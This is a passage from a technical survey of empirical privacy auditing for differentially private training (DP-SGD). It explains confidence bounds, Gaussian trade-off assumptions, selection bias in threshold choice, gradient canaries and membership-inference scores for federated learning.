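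These are the attack's true error rates, but an auditor only has counts from a limited number of runs. Suppose there are 200 runs on each side, with 10 false positives and 120 misses. The observed rates are 5% and 60%, but an attack with a true false positive rate of 8% could also produce 10 false positives by chance. The standard remedy is to replace each observed rate with its Clopper–Pearson upper limit, calculated from the binomial distribution. For 10 errors in 200 runs, the limit is 9.0%, the error rate at which 10 or fewer errors would occur only 2.5% of the time. For 120 misses, it is 66.9%. Using these limits reduces the lower bound on epsilon from 2.1 to 1.3. Each limit is too low at most 2.5% of the time, so the final bound holds with at least 95% confidence.

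The margin can erase a weak signal. Modi and colleagues consider an attack that produces 11 correct "present" answers and one false one over many runs. The raw ratio suggests an ε of about 2.4, but the confidence limits are wide enough that the true rates of correct and false "present" answers could be equal, so the certified ε is zero.

### The number of runs sets a ceiling

Even a perfect attack cannot certify an arbitrarily large ε. If an attacker makes no mistakes in n runs per side, the Clopper–Pearson limit p on each error rate solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025. For 200 runs this gives p = 1.83%, and the bound is

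$$\ln\frac{1-0.0183}{0.0183} \approx 4.0 .$$

With 1,000 runs per side, p is 0.37% and the ceiling is 5.6. With 10,000, the ceiling is 7.9, because ten times as many runs add about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. An auditor would need about 81,000 runs per side without any errors to certify an ε of 10 this way.

Jagielski and colleagues used 500 runs per side and 99% confidence, for which the highest ε an audit can certify is 4.54. When they removed the noise from DP-SGD and started every run from the same initial parameters, their attack made no errors but certified only 4.54, although the true ε was infinite. Inserting several copies of the canary lowers this ceiling. With four copies, it is 4.54/4, or about 1.1.

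An audit with a few hundred runs therefore cannot show that a proven ε of 10 is tight, however good the attack is. Modi and colleagues trained 200 models per side against a proven ε of 10. The highest value they could have obtained with this method was 4.0, so a gap of at least 6 would have remained even if the proof were exact.

### Assuming a Gaussian curve

The way past this ceiling is to assume something about the shape of the trade-off curve. Nasr and colleagues proposed using the Gaussian curve, because DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise. A single pair of error rates then determines the whole curve:

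$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\mathrm{FPR}) - \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{FNR}),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. As before, the auditor inserts the Clopper–Pearson limits in place of the observed rates. Dong and colleagues' conversion then gives the δ that goes with each ε:

$$\delta(\varepsilon) = \Phi\Big(-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}+\frac{\mu}{2}\Big) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\Big(-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}-\frac{\mu}{2}\Big).$$

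No simple formula solves this for ε, so a computer searches for the value at which δ equals the chosen figure.

For the attack with 5% false positives and 40% true positives, μ = 1.645 − 0.253 = 1.39. At δ = 0.00001, this gives an ε of about 6.4, three times the 2.1 from the generic formula. The table compares the two methods on the same error counts, at 95% confidence and δ = 0.00001.

| Runs per side | False positives | Misses | Generic ε | Gaussian ε |
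|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 120 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 600 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| Unlimited | 5% | 60% | 2.1 | 6.4 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 26 |

The methods differ so much because, at a very small δ, the ε of a Gaussian mechanism depends on extremely rare outcomes. On the curve with μ = 1.39, the generic formula reaches 6.4 only if the attacker sets the threshold so high that false positives occur about once in 20 million runs and true positives about once in 25,000. An auditor would need a very large number of runs to observe either. The Gaussian method estimates μ from common outcomes and uses it to calculate the probabilities of rare ones.

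With the generic formula, more runs don't make up for a badly placed threshold. Nasr and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian mechanism with a true ε of 1. At a false positive rate of 23%, the best possible attack gives an ε of only 0.3, even with infinitely many trials.

They also compared the methods on an extreme case, in which the training set is either empty or contains only the canary and the attacker sees every update. The generic method needed 100 million observations to come close to the theoretical ε, while the Gaussian method needed 1,000. Both reached the same value, so the Gaussian assumption was sound in that case. The last row of the table shows how much the estimate can depend on that assumption. From 200 runs without an error, the auditor concludes that ε is at least 26, although outcomes that would distinguish 26 from 10 are far too rare to appear in 200 runs.

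### Bayesian intervals

Another way to save runs is to allow for chance differently. The Clopper–Pearson method sets an upper limit on each error rate separately, then assumes that both rates are at those limits. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2023) treat the two rates together, and Nasr and colleagues summarise this method and extend it to Gaussian curves.

The auditor starts with a neutral prior belief about each error rate. After x errors in N runs, the updated belief is a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 + x and 0.5 + N − x. For any candidate ε, the auditor can compute the probability that the true pair of error rates is one that ε allows. The lower end of a 95% credible interval is the ε at which this probability reaches 2.5%. With 200 runs per side and no errors, this lower end is about 5.3, compared with 4.0 from Clopper–Pearson.

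A 95% confidence bound comes from a procedure that overshoots the true value in at most 5% of audits, whatever that value is, whereas a credible interval describes what the auditor should believe, given the prior. Nasr and colleagues add that calculating the credible interval requires a numerical approximation, and that it is unclear whether the result is still a sound lower bound. The saving in runs is also limited, since Annamalai and colleagues estimate that such audits need around a thousand.

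### Choosing the threshold on the same data

The first of the two risky shortcuts is to choose the threshold and compute ε on the same models. Jagielski and colleagues used half of their models to choose the threshold. Most later audits instead train one set of models, try every threshold on it, and report the highest ε. Nasr and colleagues did this and acknowledged that the resulting bound is "technically not valid".

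A 95% confidence bound should exceed the true ε in at most one audit out of 20, provided the auditor fixed the threshold in advance. With 200 scores on each side, there are up to 400 thresholds to try, and the highest ε tends to come from one where the attack did well by chance.

Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, measured the effect in a simulation. They drew scores from two bell curves a distance μ apart, so the true parameter was exactly μ, and ran 10,000 audits for each setting at 95% confidence. With μ = 2, the highest bound over all thresholds exceeded the true value in 8.9% of audits with 1,000 scores per side and in 19.4% with 10,000 per side. An auditor who used this method to check a correct program could therefore raise a false alarm in almost one audit out of five.

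With only 100 scores per side, the rate was 1.8%, within the 5% limit, because Clopper–Pearson bounds are very cautious to begin with. At a threshold fixed in advance, they overshot in only about 0.2% of audits in the same simulation. This margin can offset the selection bias in small audits but not in large ones.

Some auditors have defended the shortcut by pointing to a property of the Gaussian method. If the scores follow two bell curves, every threshold gives the same μ, so the choice of threshold should not matter. Dorseuil and colleagues reply that this holds for the underlying distributions but not for a finite sample, where the estimate of μ at each threshold has its own random error.

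They propose several corrections.

- **Holdout.** The auditor chooses the threshold on one part of the scores and computes the bound on the rest, as Jagielski and colleagues did.
- **K-fold.** The auditor splits the scores into five parts, chooses a threshold on one part and computes the bound on the other four. After doing this for each part in turn, the auditor may report the highest of the five bounds, provided each one allows only a fifth of the total error probability.
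- **Bonferroni correction.** The auditor fixes a list of m thresholds in advance and divides the allowed error probability by m. With 100 thresholds, the ceiling for 200 error-free runs per side falls from 4.0 to 3.2.
- **The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality.** This result supplies one margin that holds at all thresholds simultaneously. With 200 scores per side at 95% confidence, it adds 9.6 percentage points to each error rate. That is too much for thresholds with very few false positives, where the generic formula works best.

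For the attack with 10 false positives and 120 misses in 200 runs per side, the Gaussian estimate of epsilon was 3.9, but this is valid only if the auditor fixed the threshold beforehand. With the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz margin, the estimate drops to about 2.2.

Dorseuil and colleagues then reran several published audits and recomputed the bounds. The table shows their results for Nasr and colleagues' audit of a CIFAR-10 network, in which the attacker sees every update and inserts gradients. Each figure is the average of 16 repetitions.

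| Proven ε | Highest bound over all thresholds | Best bound with a valid correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 3.11 | 1.84 |
| 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| 16 | 14.08 | 11.95 |

At a proven ε of 8, the uncorrected audit reaches 85% of the budget and the corrected audit reaches 67%. The correction matters most at small budgets, where chance variation is large compared with the leakage. Across all the recomputed audits, the valid bounds were 5% to 93% lower than the uncorrected ones.

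Dorseuil and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected bounds are too conservative, so part of each drop reflects lost precision rather than error in the original figures. They regard the uncorrected figures as useful estimates of leakage but not as certified bounds. They suggest the K-fold method as a default for future audits and advise auditors to choose a correction before looking at the scores, because reporting the best of several valid bounds is another form of selection.

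The same caution applies to any other choice an auditor makes after seeing the results. Jagielski and colleagues chose their thresholds properly, but reported the best result from one, two, four and eight copies of the canary. If each of the four bounds fails at most 1% of the time, the best of them can fail up to 4% of the time, so the reported figure is only guaranteed to hold with 96% confidence, not the stated 99%.

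### When the curve is not Gaussian

The Gaussian method can overstate ε even when auditors fix the threshold in advance, however many models they train. Consider a program that publishes a single bit. If Alice's record is in the data, the bit is 1 with probability 40%, and otherwise with probability 5%. An attacker who answers "present" whenever the bit is 1 has the same error rates as in the worked example. The true ε is ln 8, or about 2.1, because the program publishes nothing else an attacker could exploit, but the Gaussian formula gives 6.4. The auditor cannot tell from error counts at a single threshold whether they came from this program or from a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1.39.

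DP-SGD is much closer to a Gaussian mechanism than to this program, but Modi and colleagues prove that two of its ordinary features can take it away from the Gaussian curve. The first is random sampling. In their example, a program holds one record with the value 0 or 1, includes it with probability one half, and adds standard normal noise. If the value is 0, the output follows a bell curve centred at 0. If the value is 1, the output comes half the time from that same curve and half the time from one centred at 1. If the trade-off curve between these two cases were Gaussian, the ratio of their probabilities at an output x would satisfy

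$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 e^{x-1/2} = e^{\mu x-\mu^2/2}$$

for some μ and for every x. For very negative x the left side approaches one half and the right side approaches zero, so no μ works.

Applying the Gaussian formula here would give a different μ at every threshold. At a false positive rate of 50%, μ is 0.44, or an ε of 1.7 at δ = 0.00001. At a false positive rate of 1%, μ is 0.69, or an ε of 2.9. The true ε is about 3.5, so both estimates are still valid lower bounds in this example. Modi and colleagues prove only that the method loses its guarantee. Whether it overestimates or underestimates ε depends on the mechanism and the threshold.

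The second feature is a hidden intermediate state. In the other example, a program first draws a secret random number. If the number is positive, the program publishes the record with noise added. Otherwise it publishes only noise. An attacker who sees only the published number faces the same mixture of two bell curves, although every step uses Gaussian noise.

Auditors usually justify the Gaussian formula with a central limit theorem for differential privacy, under which the combined curve of many similar steps approaches a Gaussian one. Consistent with this, Gomez and colleagues found that the Gaussian curve fits DP-SGD well after several hundred steps with realistic noise. Modi and colleagues point out that the theorem assumes an attacker who sees the output of every step, so it does not cover audits of the final model alone, where auditors still use the formula.

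If the attacker sees every step, the auditor can replace the Gaussian curve with one that an accountant computes numerically for the actual sampling rate and number of steps. Nasr and colleagues do this for DP-SGD with random sampling. The bound then depends on the program sampling and adding noise as the accountant's model describes.

Modi and colleagues used both shortcuts for their main results, including the 2.93, to match earlier audits and to make their own defence look as weak as possible. They also report bounds without the shortcuts. For ordinary DP-SGD, choosing the threshold on separate models often made the bound 3 to 10 times looser, and the Bonferroni correction often reduced it to almost zero.

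## How is a leakage score built from gradients during private training?

An auditor who sees every intermediate model can compute a much better leakage score than the canary's loss. At each step of DP-SGD, the auditor works out the update made to the model and measures how far it points along the canary's gradient. The auditor then combines these gradient-difference scores over the whole run.

### Recovering the noisy gradient

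At each step, DP-SGD moves the parameters by the noisy gradient sum times η/L, where η is the learning rate and L the average batch size. Anyone who has two consecutive models can undo the scaling:

$$S_t = \frac{L}{\eta}\,(\theta_t - \theta_{t+1}) = \sum_{i \in B} \mathrm{clip}_C(g_i) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I) .$$

Suppose L is 4,096, the learning rate is 2, and one parameter falls from 0.3120 to 0.3115. The noisy gradient sum for that parameter was 0.0005 × 4,096 / 2, or about 1.02.

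The formula holds for plain DP-SGD. With momentum, each update also contains a fraction of the earlier ones, which the observer must subtract first. An auditor who controls the training can record the noisy sum directly instead of calculating it, as Nasr and colleagues do.

If the batch contains the canary, the sum gains the canary's clipped gradient, c. The noise has mean zero, so the expected value of S also shifts by c. If the canary enters the batch only with probability q, the average shift is qc.

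The same subtraction helps when an auditor sees only occasional releases of a model. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) starts with the simple case of a program that publishes a running average after each new batch of data. Ten times the tenth average minus nine times the ninth is the mean of the tenth batch alone. If the canary can only have entered with that batch, the other releases contain no further information about it. The power of the best attack then depends on the batch size and on how unusual the canary is, but not on the number of batches before or after. An attacker who has only the final average must find the canary among all the data, and the signal weakens as the data accumulate.

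### Projecting the update onto the canary

The noisy sum has as many coordinates as the model has parameters, often millions, and the auditor needs one number. The standard choice is the dot product with the canary's clipped gradient, which measures how far the sum extends in that direction. If c has the full length C, dividing by C² expresses the score in units of C:

$$x_t = \frac{\langle S_t, c\rangle}{C^2} .$$

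DP-SGD's noise has the same spread in every direction, so its contribution to x is a normal variable with standard deviation σ. The canary contributes ⟨c, c⟩/C², which is 1. If the other gradients in the batch contribute nothing in this direction, x follows N(0, σ²) without the canary and N(1, σ²) with it. Dividing x by σ gives the game with two bell curves, with μ = 1/σ. For σ = 2, μ is 0.5, and an attacker who accepts 1% false positives detects the canary in 3.4% of the cases where it is present.

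The projection discards every other direction, but it loses no information about the canary. The log of the likelihood ratio between the two cases is

$$\ln \frac{p(S_t \mid \text{canary})}{p(S_t \mid \text{no canary})} = \frac{2x_t - 1}{2\sigma^2} ,$$

which depends on the millions of coordinates only through x. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on x is therefore the best possible test, and μ = 1/σ is also the limit that DP-SGD's proof sets for one step without random sampling. The audit can be tight because the score and the proof describe the same test.

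### Why the length of the update does not work

The length of a model update is a poor leakage score, as a short calculation shows. A canary adds something to the update and so should make it slightly longer, but Muthu Selva Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) remark in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* that distances between such high-dimensional outputs are hard to interpret.

For a model with a million parameters, σ = 1, and no gradients other than the canary's, the squared length of the noise is a sum of a million squared normal variables, each averaging C². Its mean is 1,000,000 C² and its standard deviation is √2,000,000 C², or about 1,400 C². Including the canary raises the mean by C², which is about 0.0007 standard deviations, whereas it shifts the projection by a full standard deviation.

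At a 1% false positive rate, a test on length detects the canary 1.002% of the time, while a test on the projection detects it 9.2% of the time. Evidence grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the length test would need about two million steps to match one step of the projection test. The gap is wider with real batches, because the length also varies with the other examples' gradients. A larger model has more noise coordinates, which make the canary's contribution to the length even harder to detect but do not affect the projection.

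### From one step to a whole run

If the canary is in every batch, the auditor can add the scores from all the steps. With σ = 10 and 100 steps, the sum has an average of 100 with the canary and 0 without it, and a standard deviation of √100 × 10 = 100 in both cases. The run therefore has μ = 1, although each step has μ = 0.1. In general, μ = √T/σ for T steps. At δ = 0.00001, μ = 1 corresponds to an ε of about 4.4, by the conversion in the previous section. Four times as many steps would give μ = 2 and an ε of about 10.

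The scores come from one training run, in which each model depends on all the earlier steps and the canary's gradient may change direction. This does not affect the sum of the scores, because the program draws new noise at every step, and that noise has the same spread in all directions, including any direction the earlier steps determine. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *Let's Ask Gauss* that the noise parts of the scores are therefore independent from step to step.

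The canary's gradient can be shorter than C, for instance once the model has learned to label the canary correctly. Suppose it has length C for the first 50 of the 100 steps and vanishes afterwards. A sum that uses only the gradient's direction, and so weights every step equally, has a shift of 50 and a standard deviation of 100, so μ is 0.5. If the auditor instead weights each step by the length of the canary's gradient, the last 50 steps, which add only noise, drop out and μ is 0.71. The unscaled dot product ⟨S, c⟩ applies this weighting automatically.

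If the canary c and the learning rate are the same at every step, the sum of the differences between consecutive models telescopes to the difference between the first model and the last. Modi and colleagues use this when they audit with a gradient canary. They insert a gradient with a single non-zero coordinate and measure how far that one parameter has moved between initialisation and the final model. They pick the coordinate by training a separate model and finding the parameter that changed most. The sum doesn't telescope for an image canary, because the image's gradient changes direction as the model changes.

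### When the canary is in only some batches

DP-SGD draws its batches at random, so the canary takes part in only a fraction q of the steps, and the auditor does not know which. Without the canary, x still follows N(0, σ²). With it, x follows a mixture: N(0, σ²) with probability 1 − q and N(1, σ²) with probability q. The likelihood ratio for one step becomes

$$\Lambda_t = 1 - q + q\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{2x_t - 1}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

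and the best score for the run is the sum of the logarithms of these ratios.

This score gives more weight to high values than to low ones. If q is 1% and σ is 0.5, a score of 2 at one step gives a ratio of 5.0, whose logarithm is 1.6, while a score of −2 gives a ratio of 0.99, whose logarithm is −0.01. In a plain sum, the two scores would cancel. But the high score is strong evidence that the canary was in that batch, while the low score means only that the canary was probably absent, as it is from 99% of batches anyway.

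How much weaker the plain sum is than the likelihood ratio depends on the noise. With q = 1%, σ = 1 and 10,000 steps, the plain sum has a μ of 1.0, and a normal approximation gives about 1.3 for the likelihood ratio. These correspond to ε of roughly 4.4 and 6.0. Agrawal and colleagues, whose summed score is part of a method for auditing with one training run, train on CIFAR-10 with σ = 2.62, a sampling rate of 8.2% and 2,500 steps. In that setting, μ is 1.56 for the plain sum and about 1.62 for the likelihood ratio, so the more complicated score would barely help an auditor.

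If a program shuffles the data into fixed batches, the canary appears exactly once in each pass. Muthu Selva Annamalai and colleagues adapt the likelihood ratio to this case. For each pass, they average exp((2x − 1)/(2σ²)) over all the batches, because the canary is equally likely to be in any of them, and then they multiply the averages from all the passes. A single high score is easy to miss among hundreds, so they also test a stronger attacker, who inserts the opposite gradient, −c, into every batch that does not contain the target record. Those batches score about −1. The batch with the canary scores about +1, and if the canary is missing, the batch that would have held it scores about 0. This makes the right batch easier to find, and the model should remain useful because only one small gradient per batch is artificial.

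### Why the canary should be orthogonal to everything else

The two bell curves are exact only if the other examples' gradients contribute nothing in the canary's direction. Otherwise, their total contribution varies from step to step because the batch is random. Agrawal and colleagues give the variance of one step's score as σ²C² + q(1 − q) Σh², where h is the projection of each ordinary gradient onto the canary's direction. The first term is the noise variance, and the second comes from random sampling.

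Even small projections matter in their CIFAR-10 settings. If each of the 50,000 training images had a projection of 0.1 C, sampling alone would add a standard deviation of 6.1 C to the score, more than twice the 2.62 C of the deliberate noise. The μ of one step would fall from 0.38 to 0.15. The images would also shift the average score by about 410 C, but a threshold can allow for this because the shift is the same with and without the canary.

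A Dirac canary, which is a gradient with a single non-zero coordinate, largely avoids the problem. A clipped gradient of length C spread over a million coordinates has a typical value of 0.001 C in each, so sampling adds a standard deviation of only 0.06 C. The canary also always has the full length C, whatever the model has learned. The score is just the noisy sum for one parameter divided by C, like the 1.02 in the example at the start.

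Canary gradients are constructed to have full length, but ordinary examples can still interfere with the scores because they produce large gradients in some parameters. Agrawal and colleagues checked for this interference on their CIFAR-10 model by comparing the scores of canaries that were absent from training with the scores that noise alone would produce. The two distributions agreed except in the extreme tails, where there were few scores.

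Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, explain theoretically which canaries work. They study a program that publishes the average of its records, which is close to what one step of DP-SGD does with clipped gradients. How easily a record can be detected depends on its Mahalanobis distance from the population, which measures each coordinate in units of its standard deviation. A canary that deviates by 1 in a single coordinate is at a distance of 2 if that coordinate's standard deviation is 0.5, and 100 if it is 0.01. The leakage is proportional to the squared distance divided by the number of records. Added noise and random sampling both reduce it.

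This suggests that when ordinary gradients vary in every direction, the score should give less weight to the coordinates in which they vary a lot. Michel and colleagues do this in their score for DP-SGD, weighting the match between the parameter update and the canary's gradient by the inverse of the gradients' covariance. The attacker must estimate that covariance from reference data. In their audits of a simple classifier on Fashion-MNIST, this was the only attack whose lower bound on ε stayed above zero as the number of released models grew.

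Nasr and colleagues compared the Dirac canary with a gradient whose coordinates are all equal and with one drawn at random from a normal distribution, each scaled to length C. The Dirac canary did best, but only slightly. The random canary should do nearly as well, because a random direction in a million dimensions is nearly orthogonal to any given gradient. Choosing a new coordinate for the Dirac canary at every step also made little difference.

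### Canaries that are ordinary inputs

With an input canary, the attacker has less control because they can influence the gradient's direction and length only through the pixels and label. Nasr and colleagues tested four kinds of image canary while still letting the attacker see every update.

- **Mislabelled.** A test image with a randomly chosen wrong label.
- **Blank.** An image whose pixels are all zero.
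- **Adversarial.** A test image altered by small steps to mislead the model.
- **Crafted.** An image optimised so that its gradient is orthogonal to the typical gradient.

To craft an image, the attacker first computes the current model's average gradient over a set of images from the same distribution as the training data. The attacker cannot use the real training images, because seeing their gradients without noise would give it more information than differential privacy assumes. Starting from an ordinary image, the attacker changes the pixels step by step to reduce the cosine of the angle between the image's gradient and that average. A cosine of zero means that the two are orthogonal.

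The crafted images gave significantly higher lower bounds than the other three. But the method removes only the overlap with the average gradient, so individual gradients can still have large projections of opposite signs. These projections cancel in the average but add to the variance of the score.

A long gradient does not make up for a poor direction, because clipping cuts it to length C. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) tests canary images optimised by metagradient descent, which adjusts them using derivatives taken through the training process. Its simplest baseline is images chosen only to maximise the length of their gradients. On Fashion-MNIST with a proven ε of 8, the long-gradient images gave an empirical ε of 0.28 for a network trained privately from scratch, and the optimised ones gave 0.36. For a network that was only fine-tuned privately,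 the values were 0.29 and 0.82. These were one-run audits, which tend to give low values, so the comparison between canaries is more informative than the values themselves.

Modi and colleagues ran into a limit of input canaries when they tried to use images to reproduce an attack they had designed, which needed gradients of particular sizes. They chose a single-layer network, where an example's gradient lines up with its features, and tried images with one bright pixel, random images and adversarially optimised images. None worked, because they could not reliably control the size of the gradients from one pass over the data to the next.

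### The white-box audit of Nasr and colleagues

Nasr and colleagues used these scores to build an audit that takes about as much computation as two ordinary training runs, whereas audits of the final model can take hundreds or thousands of runs. Their algorithm does the following at every step.

1. Draw two batches independently from the same training data.
2. Clip and add up the gradients in each batch, and add fresh noise to each sum.
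3. Add the canary's gradient to the second sum only.
4. Record the dot product of each sum with the canary's gradient.
5. Update the model with the first sum.

Each step therefore yields one score without the canary and one with it. A run of 2,500 steps gives 2,500 of each, which the auditor treats as if they came from 2,500 separate models. *Auditing Differential Privacy Guarantees Using Density Estimation* (2024) restates the method with the noise written as N(0, C²σ²), whereas Nasr and colleagues include C in σ.

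The auditor uses the two sets of scores to estimate a lower bound on the μ of a single step, as in the previous section. The matching noise multiplier is 1/μ. The auditor then enters this multiplier into a privacy accountant, with the real sampling rate and number of steps, to get an ε for the whole run.

In most of the experiments, the second batch of each pair always contains the canary, although an ordinary example would be there only with probability q. Nasr and colleagues explain that they wanted to check the clipping and the noise, not the sampling. The choice also has a large statistical benefit. At Agrawal and colleagues' settings for a proven ε of 8, σ is 2.62 and one step has μ = 0.38. With 2,500 scores per side and a threshold halfway between the two averages, the Clopper–Pearson margin lowers the estimate of μ by 0.10, to 0.28. If the canary entered only 8.2% of the batches, the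 average shift would be 0.03 standard deviations, far smaller than the margin, and the audit would not certify any leakage.

The same calculation shows how much of the remaining gap is due to chance. An estimate of μ = 0.28 corresponds to a noise multiplier of about 3.6, which gives an ε of a little over 5 for the whole run. Even a perfect canary on a correct program would therefore be expected to certify an ε of only about 5 when the budget is 8. Nasr and colleagues report 5.80 for a network with the same batch size, number of steps and budget, using the threshold that gave the highest bound, so their canary was about as good as a canary can be.

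### Results with gradient canaries

The table shows the empirical ε that Nasr and colleagues obtained with Dirac canaries, using 95% Bayesian intervals and δ = 0.00001. The wide ResNet and the small convolutional network are standard image classifiers. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records. The last row is for a dataset of random pixels and labels with as many images as CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and network | Proven ε = 1 | Proven ε = 4 | Proven ε = 8 | Proven ε = 16 |
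|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 0.95 | 3.73 | 7.09 | 13.95 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 0.94 | 3.80 | 7.12 | 13.80 |
| Purchase | 0.89 | 3.60 | 6.94 | 13.80 |
| Random data, wide ResNet | 0.90 | 3.52 | 7.12 | 15.14 |

At a proven ε of 8, the wide ResNet labelled about 79% of test images correctly, so the audit did not depend on ruining the model's accuracy. A 2021 audit by Nasr and a different team also let the attacker see every update and insert gradients. It came close to the proven value only when the attacker chose the whole dataset, and on CIFAR-10 it measured an ε of less than 1 when the proven value was 8.

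Most of the improvement comes from using the exact trade-off curve of the noise. For the wide ResNet at ε = 8, the audit estimate with Clopper–Pearson limits is 5.80 using that curve and 3.63 using the generic formula. Bayesian intervals raise these estimates to 7.09 and 5.07. All four use thresholds chosen from the same scores they are computed from, a shortcut that Dorseuil and colleagues later corrected.

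The rows are similar, although other researchers had suggested that leakage depends on the dataset even when the attacker sees every update. Nasr and colleagues attribute that impression to weak attacks. When the canary is orthogonal to the other gradients, the score is the noise plus the canary's own contribution, so the dataset has little effect on it.

### Results with input canaries

When the attack used crafted images instead of crafted gradients, the results depended on the network. The lower bounds for the wide ResNet were almost tight for proven budgets below 10, regardless of the dataset, but there was a large gap between the lower bounds and the proven budgets for the small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. This fits the account above, because an image's gradient is computed through the network, and some networks make it easier to produce a distinctive one.

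Nasr and colleagues took these scores only from the first 250 of the 2,500 steps, because those steps gave higher bounds than the whole run. Including scores from late in training weakened the audit on CIFAR-10 but not on the random dataset, and the researchers left the reason open. If an auditor measures only the early steps and composes the result as though all 2,500 leaked equally, the total for an image canary can be too high.

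They also found that a wide ResNet with 40 layers leaked slightly more than one with 16, although the generic formula predicted less leakage. Training on several altered copies of each image made no consistent difference to leakage. The program averages the gradients of the copies before clipping, so one image can still change the sum by at most C.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The scores come from single steps, so the auditor has to calculate the ε for the whole run by composition instead of measuring it directly. The square-root rule for μ is exact when the same record takes part in every step, but with random sampling the result depends on the accountant. An error in the accountant would affect both the proven ε and the empirical ε, so the two could agree while both were wrong.

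Keeping the canary in every batch has a similar drawback. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that their audit would probably miss incorrect batch sampling, since it doesn't measure how often a record is drawn. It can still catch mistakes in clipping and noise, which later sections cover. Annamalai and colleagues call an audit end-to-end if it leaves the program unmodified and uses only its output. They consider Nasr and colleagues' audit efficient but not end-to-end, and warn that audits that are not end-to-end may miss a large class of errors.

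Sampling the canary the way the program samples other examples would remove this blind spot but make the statistics harder. When Nasr and colleagues tried it on a simple noisy mechanism with a sampling rate of one quarter, the attacker made more errors than the minimum the accountant's curve allowed, especially at high false positive rates. They conclude that a tight audit with sampling may need very low false positive rates and carefully placed thresholds, and therefore many more scores.

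The remaining assumption is about what the attacker can do. When a trainer computes the gradients and publishes only the finished model, an empirical ε of 7 against a proven bound of 8 is evidence that the noise and clipping work and that the proof is nearly exact for the attacker it describes. It does not estimate how much someone with only the finished model could learn.

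## Which other gradient-based measures give a bound on epsilon, and which do not?

The projection score leads to a lower bound on ε because the auditor can count its errors with and without the canary. Of the other gradient-based measures, some give an upper bound on ε, some bound it only for part of a record, and some don't bound it at all.

| Measure | What it computes | What it can show about ε |
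|---|---|---|
| Norm difference | How much an update shrinks when the attacker subtracts a candidate's gradient | Lower bound, if an auditor counts errors with and without the candidate |
| Per-instance sensitivity | How far one particular record moves the update | Upper bound for that record in that dataset |
| Attribute audit | How well an attacker detects one changed attribute in a noisy gradient | Lower bound for one attribute and one step |
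| Gradient inversion | How closely an image rebuilt from a gradient matches the original | Indicator only |
| Mutual-information score | Estimated average dependence between data and gradients | Indicator only |

### The norm-difference attack

In federated learning, each participant (a client) sends its updates to a central server. *Effective Passive Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning Against Overparameterized Models* (Li, Li and Ribeiro, 2023) considers an attacker who only watches the traffic between the server and one client. The attacker has a candidate image and wants to know whether the client trained on it.

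Let G be the client's update, rescaled into a sum of gradients, and g the gradient of the candidate image. The attacker compares the squared length of G with the squared length of G after subtracting g. Expanding the square gives

$$\|G\|^2 - \|G - g\|^2 = 2\langle G, g\rangle - \|g\|^2 .$$

The last term does not depend on the update, so for a given candidate the difference is the projection score, scaled and shifted by constants. If g has the full length C, the difference equals C²(2x − 1), where x is the projection score from the previous section. Dividing it by 2σ²C² gives (2x − 1)/(2σ²), the log-likelihood ratio for one noisy step. No other test does better when the candidate is either certain to be in the batch or certain not to be.

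The norm difference avoids the weakness of an update's plain length because the two lengths it compares contain the same noise, most of which cancels. With σ = 1, the difference has a standard deviation of only 2C² and a mean of C² if the candidate is present and −C² if it is absent.

These averages assume that the other gradients in the batch are orthogonal to g. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey of privacy attacks on federated learning, explains why this is often nearly true. In large networks that generalise well, the gradients of different examples behave like independent random high-dimensional vectors, which are almost orthogonal. The attacker can therefore set the threshold near zero without any private training data.

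*Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) describes a companion attack that uses the cosine of the angle between the update and the candidate's gradient. With DP-SGD's noise, the length of the update hardly changes between steps, so the cosine is almost proportional to the projection. According to the survey, both attacks remain effective under privacy protection mechanisms. Under DP-SGD, the budget limits how effective they can be.

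An auditor who controls the training can turn the norm difference into a lower bound on ε by measuring the attack's error rates. With σ = 1 and a threshold of zero, the attack has a false positive rate of 31% and a true positive rate of 69%. For that step, the generic formula gives an ε of 0.8, and the Gaussian formula gives 4.4 at δ = 0.00001. An outside attacker cannot rerun the client's training with and without the image, so they have only a guess about one image and no error rates to convert.

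Clients often take several training steps before they send an update. The candidate's gradient changes between those steps, so an attacker who computes it only on the starting model gets a weaker score. A bound from that score would still be valid, but lower.

### Replacing the worst case with the actual data

The proof for DP-SGD assumes that one record can move the gradient sum by as much as the clipping norm C. Most records move it by less, so one could measure the movement and use that smaller value in place of C.

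Bernau, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit $\epsilon$ in differentially private deep learning*, distinguish two kinds of sensitivity. The global sensitivity of a function f is the largest change that one record can cause in any dataset. The local sensitivity fixes the dataset D and considers only its neighbours:

$$GS = \max_{D,D'} \|f(D)-f(D')\|, \qquad LS(D) = \max_{D'} \|f(D)-f(D')\| .$$

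A textbook formula converts sensitivity into the ε of a single step with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{s} .$$

For a clipping norm of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 10 and δ = 0.00001, the global sensitivity gives ε = 0.48. If the gradient sum differs by at most 0.2 between the actual dataset and any of its neighbours, the local sensitivity gives ε = 0.10.

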